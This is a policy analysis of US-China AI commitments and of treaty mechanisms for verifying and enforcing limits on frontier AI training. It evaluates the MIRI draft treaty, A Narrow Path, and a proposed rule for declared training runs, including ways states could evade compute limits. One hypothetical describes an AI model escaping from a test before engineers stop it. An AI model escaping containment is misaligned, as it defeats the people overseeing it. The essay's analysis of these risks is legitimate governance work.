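China's complaints about chip controls at the Geneva talks were open bargaining. The Americans could see what China wanted and decline to discuss it, and neither side had promised to exclude the subject. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the talks' results as modest. The channel lapsed when the American administration changed, so China's conduct in Geneva did not end it.

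### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Society called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the United States and China had reached.

The 2024 statement by the United States and China that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons required little change from either country. The United States gave up nothing, because it had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022. For China the public commitment was new, but there is no evidence that Beijing had planned to let a machine make the decision.

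In the Lima statement, Biden and Xi did not say that they would keep AI out of warning and planning. Suppose that an AI system in a warning centre reports incoming missiles, identifies the attacker and recommends targets, and a president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a strike, this use of AI wouldn't circumvent the statement, because a human would still have made the decision, even though the AI supplied nearly everything the president knew.

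Neither country is known to have broken the promise. Outsiders have almost no means of finding out, and neither government would advertise it.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The talks resumed under Trump. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, and China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the proposal left out chip export controls, which had troubled the talks in Geneva.

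Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Both governments then published their results, the United States in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and China in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI together:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
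| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House claimed Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence". China's text didn't use the term. The difference comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the technology.

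The two texts contain the same promise if "super intelligence" is just Trump's name for AI, but most researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people. If an ordinary model shut down a port, a government that wanted to keep quiet could say the incident did not involve "super intelligence". Neither government is known to have used the wording that way, and a shared definition would remove that excuse.

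The larger gap is what the two governments left out of both texts. Bessent wanted each country to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models caused serious trouble. But as of 17 November, no public statement explained who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

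When states haven't agreed which AI accidents they must report, it is hard to accuse one of a breach for staying silent. Suppose one of Arden's models escapes from a test and its engineers stop it. If Arden warns Borland, it reveals something about the model and loses 2 units. If Arden says nothing and the trouble spreads to Borland's networks, Borland may mistake it for an attack, and Arden would then lose 20. Assuming a warning prevents that mistake, Arden does better by warning Borland only if the chance of the trouble spreading is above one in ten. So even a government with no hostile plans would report the accidents most likely to cross the border and keep its near misses secret, though its rival might want to know about those too.

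A government acting in bad faith could use the channel to ask intrusive questions about a rival's models, or to pass off a deliberate act as an accident. The two countries have not yet shown that the channel works, so there is no such misuse to judge.

The September texts contained one promise with a date, the exchange in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that Bessent had earlier said officials would discuss the rules for incident warnings in Shenzhen. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview afterwards mentions such a session. Officials may have held one without announcing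 it, but if they didn't, both governments missed the date.

### The Shenzhen understanding

China has not publicly confirmed the promise about military decisions that Bessent described. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes only Xi's general remark about keeping AI under human control. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese adds only one detail about AI, that Trump proposed cooperation on superintelligence as well as on farm goods and energy.

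Xi had already said at the White House in September that AI's development should always be "under human control", so his use of the same phrase in Shenzhen is poor evidence that he accepted anything further there.

Neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on basic safety measures, but it didn't list any, and Xinhua's reports don't mention them.

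Several explanations fit these facts. Xi may have agreed in private and preferred not to announce it. Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise, or the two sides may have understood the same conversation differently. Xinhua says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and that plan could still include a military promise.

The arrangement suits both governments for now. The Trump administration can claim the promise as an achievement and may later accuse China of breaking it. China can take credit for supporting human control while denying that it promised anything about its armed forces. These positions could lead to exploitation by accusation and by definition, but neither government has yet used the arrangement against the other.

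How much the promise would change depends on which of Bessent's two versions is right. A directive that has governed American autonomous weapons since 2012 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows weapons to choose and strike targets by themselves if senior officials have reviewed the weapons, and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Promising to involve humans in "any military decisions" could require real changes in American practice, but promising that no "major military operation" will begin without a human would require almost none, because no government is known to want a machine to start a war.

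Bessent said the understanding would survive the contest for AI supremacy because it had "nothing to do with competition". That is true of the narrow version. Under the broad version, an army that waited for human approval could lose to one that didn't, so each side would have a reason to cheat.

### Chips, copied models and smuggling

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to AsiaOne, the measures also covered data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the curbs as a test of the US-China truce.

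The timing was provocative, but this competition fell outside the pledges. The United States had not promised to sell China chips or rent it computing power, and Bessent had kept export controls out of the incident proposal. Washington also reportedly loosened its controls in May, around the time of the Beijing summit, by clearing about ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan a decent peace at the Trump Xi summit*. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese firms had ordered few of them while China tried to develop its own.

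American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models by distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. In February 2026 Anthropic said the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. This would break Anthropic's terms of use. Anthropic knows its own traffic well, but it also competes with the accused companies and has argued for tighter chip controls.

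The only promise between the US and China that might apply to collecting a model's answers through false accounts is Obama and Xi's 2015 agreement against stealing business secrets by hacking. Someone would have to show that this collection counts as hacking, and that the Chinese government knew of it and helped. Anthropic's accusation concerns companies, so it doesn't establish either point.

Chip smuggling is easier to prove, but it is no easier to call a treaty violation, because China never promised to help enforce American export controls, which it regards as illegitimate. On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had broken American law by exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, including H200s. On the same day Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved buyers in China.

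For now, chip smuggling does little to show that China has cheated on an AI pledge. It would matter much more under an agreement like the one Daley proposes, because smuggled chips could power an undeclared training run.

### AI in war

China and the United States kept building military AI while they discussed restraint. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned Chinese arms maker, presented a vehicle that uses a DeepSeek model and can drive itself on support missions. A year later the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Defence officials said they had no plans for either use, but they objected to letting a supplier set the limits.

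The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran that same month shows that a promise of human involvement might change little. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

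The number of officers who approved the targets isn't public. If ten had worked around the clock to approve 1,000 targets in a day, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. A human would have been involved in every decision, but few would have had time to find out that a map was years old.

The Shenzhen understanding came nine months later, so none of this broke it. The same conduct would not clearly break it today either, because Bessent described no minimum time for review and no duty to check the machine's information.

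### Why there are so few breaches

Nobody has shown that the United States or China broke any of these AI commitments, mainly because they committed to so little. They promised to study risks, talk, set up a channel and leave one decision to humans, and the only number they specified was the date of a meeting.

Keeping a promise merely to hold talks is weak evidence of whether either government would keep a harder promise, because an insincere government would hold the talks too.

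What China and the United States have refused to do is more informative than their commitments. China's conduct since 2023 is consistent with wanting broad rules and shared technology but no verifiable limits, as a defender of Dodge and Hochberg would expect. Much of the American record is also consistent with this, apart from the shared technology. Neither government has offered the other a limit on training, a common safety test that a model must pass, or access to a single data centre. Each may be avoiding limits because it expects the other to cheat or because it doesn't want to be limited, and its public conduct would look the same either way.

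Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish one agreed sentence on military decisions, in English and Chinese, or say which incidents require a warning. Either commitment would be specific enough for each country to tell if the other broke it.

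## Which treaty designs make exploitation harder?

Clear wording helps a government recognise a breach, but a treaty also has to settle who may investigate, who may respond and how a member can leave. Negotiators have tried many rules for these matters since the Cold War. All of them have drawbacks, and several give a dishonest government a new way to exploit the treaty.

### Inspections that need no permission

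New START made secret violations harder by combining declarations with on-site inspections. The United States and Russia listed their missiles, launchers and bombers in a database, which they updated every six months. By 2020 they had also exchanged 19,852 notices of movements and other activity, about six a day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

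Under New START, inspectors checked each country's declarations. Each country could make 18 visits a year, up to ten of them at sites with deployed weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). At these sites, inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

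Inspecting just ten missiles a year is enough to expose large-scale cheating. If a country had 400 deployed missiles and had secretly added warheads to 40 of them, ten missiles chosen at random would have about a 65 per cent chance each year of including at least one of the 40. If it had overloaded only four, the chance would be about 10 per cent, but four missiles would hardly change the balance. Each government also had a right to the visits, so it didn't have to accuse the other before using one. But inspectors still needed the host country to admit them, and in 2022 Russia stopped doing so.

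The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule for suspected violations. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The accused state can cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers, but it cannot refuse the inspectors.

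No member has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. A government that demands an inspection risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and they might miss a real violation because the host can keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. The United States also weakened the rule in 1998, when Congress let the president refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security, an exception that the convention does not contain. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, but there is no evidence of this because no one has ever demanded one.

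### Limits that tighten without a new treaty

A fixed limit becomes easier to circumvent as technology changes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties vote to tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list. The change needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The new schedule binds every party after six months, and national parliaments don't need to ratify it.

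The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of ozone-depleting chemicals, by 1998. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. In practice they have acted by consensus, but a reluctant government has less reason to hold out because the parties could vote instead.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol is slower than tightening limits on one it already covers, because it takes an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and the parties did not agree to restrict hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

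The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some 40 countries coordinate their controls on exports of arms and dual-use technology, has no voting rule. It updates its control lists by consensus, so a single member can block a change. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports accusations that Russia has undermined the arrangement in this way.

Majority voting has a drawback for a powerful state, which may be bound by a limit it opposed. It is also useless in an agreement between two countries. Two countries could instead agree to a schedule that changes the limit every year unless both vote to stop it. A state that wanted to keep an outdated limit would then need its rival's consent.

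### Trade rules for countries that stay outside

A country can also gain from an agreement by never joining it while its competitors accept its limits. The Montreal Protocol discouraged this by barring its members from trading the restricted chemicals with non-members, and later from importing non-members' goods that contained them, such as refrigerators.

A ban on trade with non-members becomes more powerful as more countries join the treaty. Suppose Arden would lose 4 units a year by obeying the treaty, or half a unit a year for each trading partner in the treaty if it stayed out. Arden would stay out if six partners had joined, since it would lose only 3 units, but it would do better to join if ten had, since staying out would then lose it 5.

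Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol, but the trade rules are only part of the reason. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members had set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues examined 211 environmental treaties and protocols. Agreements that offered aid to developing countries had more than seven times as many ratifications as otherwise similar ones. Precise targets reduced ratifications by 30 per cent, while monitoring and enforcement had no detectable effect. Bernauer and colleagues concede that many of the enforcement provisions may have been too weak to deter countries from joining.

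Members of an AI agreement could similarly sell advanced chips only to countries that accept its rules. This would put pressure on countries that need to import chips, but much less on China if its own chips improve, and none on the United States. Countries outside the agreement would also reasonably suspect its members of protecting their own companies.

### Getting round a veto

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States and its allies wanted to be able to restore the United Nations' sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed that in the Security Council. The negotiators therefore agreed on a procedure that diplomats called "snapback". If any participant in the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto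 could block that vote, but it could not stop the sanctions from returning.

In August 2020, the United States became the first state to try to use the Iran nuclear deal's enforcement clause. It had broken the deal by abandoning it in 2018, while Iran was still complying, but argued that it remained a participant for the purpose of restoring sanctions. Nearly all the other members of the UN Security Council rejected this argument, and the United Nations did not act on the American complaint.

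Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, when Iran was far over the deal's limits and the procedure was due to expire that October. The Council voted down a resolution to keep the sanctions off, and the sanctions returned a month after the trigger. Russia and China called the snapback legally void and said they would not recognise it. They argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and failed to deliver the economic benefits they had promised Iran.

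Snapback worked as intended inside the Council. But sanctions work only if governments apply them, and a state that loses its veto over a decision can still ignore it. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it depended on Chinese or American officials to penalize their own country.

### Expiry, exit and partial suspension

A treaty can also disadvantage a country that keeps obeying terms that no longer make sense while the other side has found a way around them. Treaties usually guard against this with an end date and a right to withdraw. New START had the same "supreme interests" clause as the ABM Treaty and would have ended three months after either country invoked it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017).

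Neither country used that right, but the treaty still expired in February 2026. It allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had agreed to in 2021, and by 2026 relations were too poor for them to replace it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. A fixed end date also lets both sides prepare for it. Under an AI agreement, companies could stockpile chips and plan large training runs to start on the day the limit lapsed.

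Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year cap on training, with a possible two-year extension. Meanwhile, a new organisation would determine what must be true before the cap can safely be raised. Members could leave with four months' notice. Finke bases that period on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far, which took about four months. A country outside the agreement could build one that quickly, and members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau required longer notice.

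The notice period for withdrawal also has to be long enough for the remaining states to restart their programmes. If Arden leaves with four months' notice and Borland needs six months to restart, Arden gets a two-month lead without breaking any rule.

Ending a treaty is often too drastic a response to a breach. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 units a year to Borland, and a minor violation by Arden reduces that to 9. Borland still benefits from staying, so its threat to quit is hard to believe, and Arden can keep committing minor violations. If Borland can instead suspend a single provision worth 1 unit to itself and 2 to Arden, it might actually do so.

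The United States responded in kind in 2023 after Russia suspended its part in New START. Washington stopped sharing its own detailed data and notices and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but each step left them with less information about whether the other was doing so. Aarne and Petrie expect an AI agreement based on verification to depend on a similar threat, since states would probably respond to a violator by ceasing to verify and comply themselves.

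Most treaties don't specify any punishment for violations. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' records and found formal punishments in 33 per cent of them, but in only 17 per cent of those on security. Even that figure relies on a generous definition of punishment, which includes a right to complain to the Security Council. The Biological Weapons Convention meets this definition, although the Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council action against itself.

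Koremenos argues that governments often leave punishments out of treaties on purpose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has none, although the temptation to cheat is strong. In her view, its members understand that a violator may be punished anyway. Unwritten penalties are flexible, but they favour powerful states, which can decide whom to punish and how severely. A weaker party to an AI agreement would therefore have good reason to ask for written penalties.

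### When states exploit the enforcement

A state risks little by accusing a rival if nobody can check the charge. In 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with a toxin weapon known as "yellow rain". Independent scientists later concluded that the yellow spots in the samples were mostly bee droppings, but the United States never withdrew the accusation. In 2022 Russia used the Biological Weapons Convention's complaint procedure to accuse the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for a Security Council inquiry. Finke notes that a Russian parliamentary commission published a report repeating the charge in 2023.

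The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some protection, because its council can make a state that abuses a challenge inspection pay towards the cost. Limiting how many inspections a state can demand also helps, since a government that wastes them on harassment will have none left when it has a real suspicion. But the inspected state could exploit the limit by building a few suspicious-looking sites for its rival to use up inspections on.

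Inspectors can also spy, as the CIA's penetration of the teams in Iraq showed, but a government may find it simpler to put pressure on the organisation that employs them. In April 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whom it accused of mismanagement. Bustani said the reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was moving towards war. States voted 48 to seven for the dismissal, with 43 abstentions, but an international labour tribunal ruled it unlawful the next year. In 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the same organisation's network.

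### The MIRI draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, have written the most detailed draft treaty on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for any above 10²². Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips into declared, monitored sites. The draft would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, because better methods would otherwise let a small hidden cluster do the work of a large one. Scher and colleagues don't think governments are ready to sign it, and they describe its numbers as guesses.

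The draft's rules on procedure would be easier to exploit than its technical ones. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any decision, including one to carry out a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the chemical convention but reversed its most important feature, which is that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. Under the draft, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Inspectors stationed at declared sites could still work there, but challenge inspections are meant for undeclared sites. The council would also need consensus to find a violation or order a penalty, so either country could protect its allies as well as itself.

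New limits would also need the approval of both council members. The head of the agreement's technical body could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without that approval. A government that had found a way round the old limit could therefore withhold its approval and wait for the old limit to return.

The draft is permissive where the chemical convention is strict, and it also authorises force. A member with "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each action afterwards, but the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Except in emergencies, the attacker could use force only as a last resort. It would also have to publish its reasons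 and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not seize territory or overthrow a government. Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says. Still, if a government suspected its rival of hiding a data centre, a veto could block an inspection but not an air strike.

Other countries would have little protection against the two leaders. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any large permitted run, whoever wanted to carry it out. The technical body would have access to the code and data and would pass everything it received to the United States and China. In another version of the draft, published as *Article IV* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the monitoring agency would keep this information to itself unless it found a violation. That rule would protect secrets better, though the two countries might not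 trust the agency's findings without seeing the evidence.

The two countries could also amend the agreement for everyone without asking the other members. A country that disliked the result could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. A government less sure of the danger would see a treaty that two other countries could rewrite and that it could not safely leave.

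A small change would remove the worst of these weaknesses. Inspections would go ahead unless the United States and China both objected, so neither country could block an inspection of itself on its own.

### *A Narrow Path* in China

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licences for models above a certain size. National regulators would enforce the rules and could halt a training run, revoke a licence or dissolve a company. The plan depends on these regulators being independent enough from politicians.

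China's AI regulators answer to the Communist Party and tend to enforce rules in campaigns, strictly for a time and then less so. If the leadership decided that a laboratory was vital, the regulators could not close it.

Local officials could hide violations without any order from Beijing, because a successful AI company brings their region investment and prestige. Under China's 2013–2017 plan to cut air pollution, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A city with a prized AI laboratory might similarly delay inspectors or alter test results. If the United States found the violation, it would have no easy way to tell whether the Chinese government had ordered it.

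*A Narrow Path* also expects companies to partly police themselves, which some Chinese and Western companies have failed to do. The Chinese online retailer Pinduoduo's app exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them.

Independent regulators are a doubtful basis for a treaty in the United States too. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their important regulations to the White House for review. A treaty would be harder to exploit if it required results that foreigners could measure, however each country organises its regulators. There is a precedent in China's civil nuclear industry, where the Party supervises the national regulators but international inspectors check the technical facts at some plants.

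Measurable results would not stop a country's interests from changing. While China depends on imported chips, the threat of losing them gives it a reason to comply, but that reason would fade as its own industry caught up. *A Narrow Path* addresses the risk of a whole country defecting, but only in a later phase, after the treaty is in place.

### A design for declared training runs

Daley's rule on declaring large training runs could include most of these features. The version below illustrates how, but American and Chinese negotiators would have to agree on the numbers.

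| Feature | Rule | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, by companies or government, at home or abroad; runs that feed one model count together | Splitting a run or moving it to another country |
| Notice | 30 days before a run begins | Surprise |
| Updating | The threshold falls to a third each year unless both countries agree to keep it | Using better methods to stay under an old limit |
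| Visits | Ten a year to any suspected site, within 72 hours and without the host's consent | Hiding a run or vetoing an inspection |
| Response | Written steps that each country can take without a vote | Minor violations and deadlock |
| Joint office | Compares records but cannot declare a breach | Capture |
| Duration | Two years, renewable; four months' notice to leave, with visits continuing | Lock-in and sudden exit |

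The rule has a two-year term because its threshold has to fall as training methods improve. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would need 289 days to reach the first threshold, but only 32 days after two reductions. By then, visits and satellites would have little chance of finding the cluster in time, and the two governments should have to decide again whether the rule is worth keeping.

Suppose Arden's satellites photograph unusual cooling equipment at an undeclared building in Borland. Arden uses one of its ten visits to inspect the building. Borland may cover unrelated machines, but it must let the inspectors count the chips and read the sealed records. If they find an undeclared run, Arden may carry out a run of the same size without notice. It may also take further steps that both countries agreed on in advance. Daley suggests closer inspection or a suspension of access to each other's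 markets. If the inspectors find nothing, Arden has used up a visit and gained no right to suspend anything, which makes a false accusation less attractive. If Borland refuses to admit them, Arden may stop declaring its own runs after ten days, but must resume once Borland admits the inspectors.

Countries could still exploit this design in several ways. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could reach the original threshold in 29 days, so inspectors might arrive after Borland had trained the model and copied it elsewhere. The countries would argue over which runs count towards "one model", especially when a company trains a new system on an older one's answers. Arden could use its visits to inspect military data centres that it wanted to see for other reasons. Either country could gain by running permitted models for longer, which the rule does not limit. Scher and Thiergart also warn that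 advances in spreading training across many sites could make the checks much harder.

The steps for responding to a breach also give governments a faster way out of the agreement. A government that wanted to leave could give four months' notice and take the blame. Or it could refuse a visit on some pretext, wait ten days for its rival to stop declaring runs, and then say that the rival had ended the arrangement. A longer wait would slow this tactic, but it would also give a real violator more time to finish.
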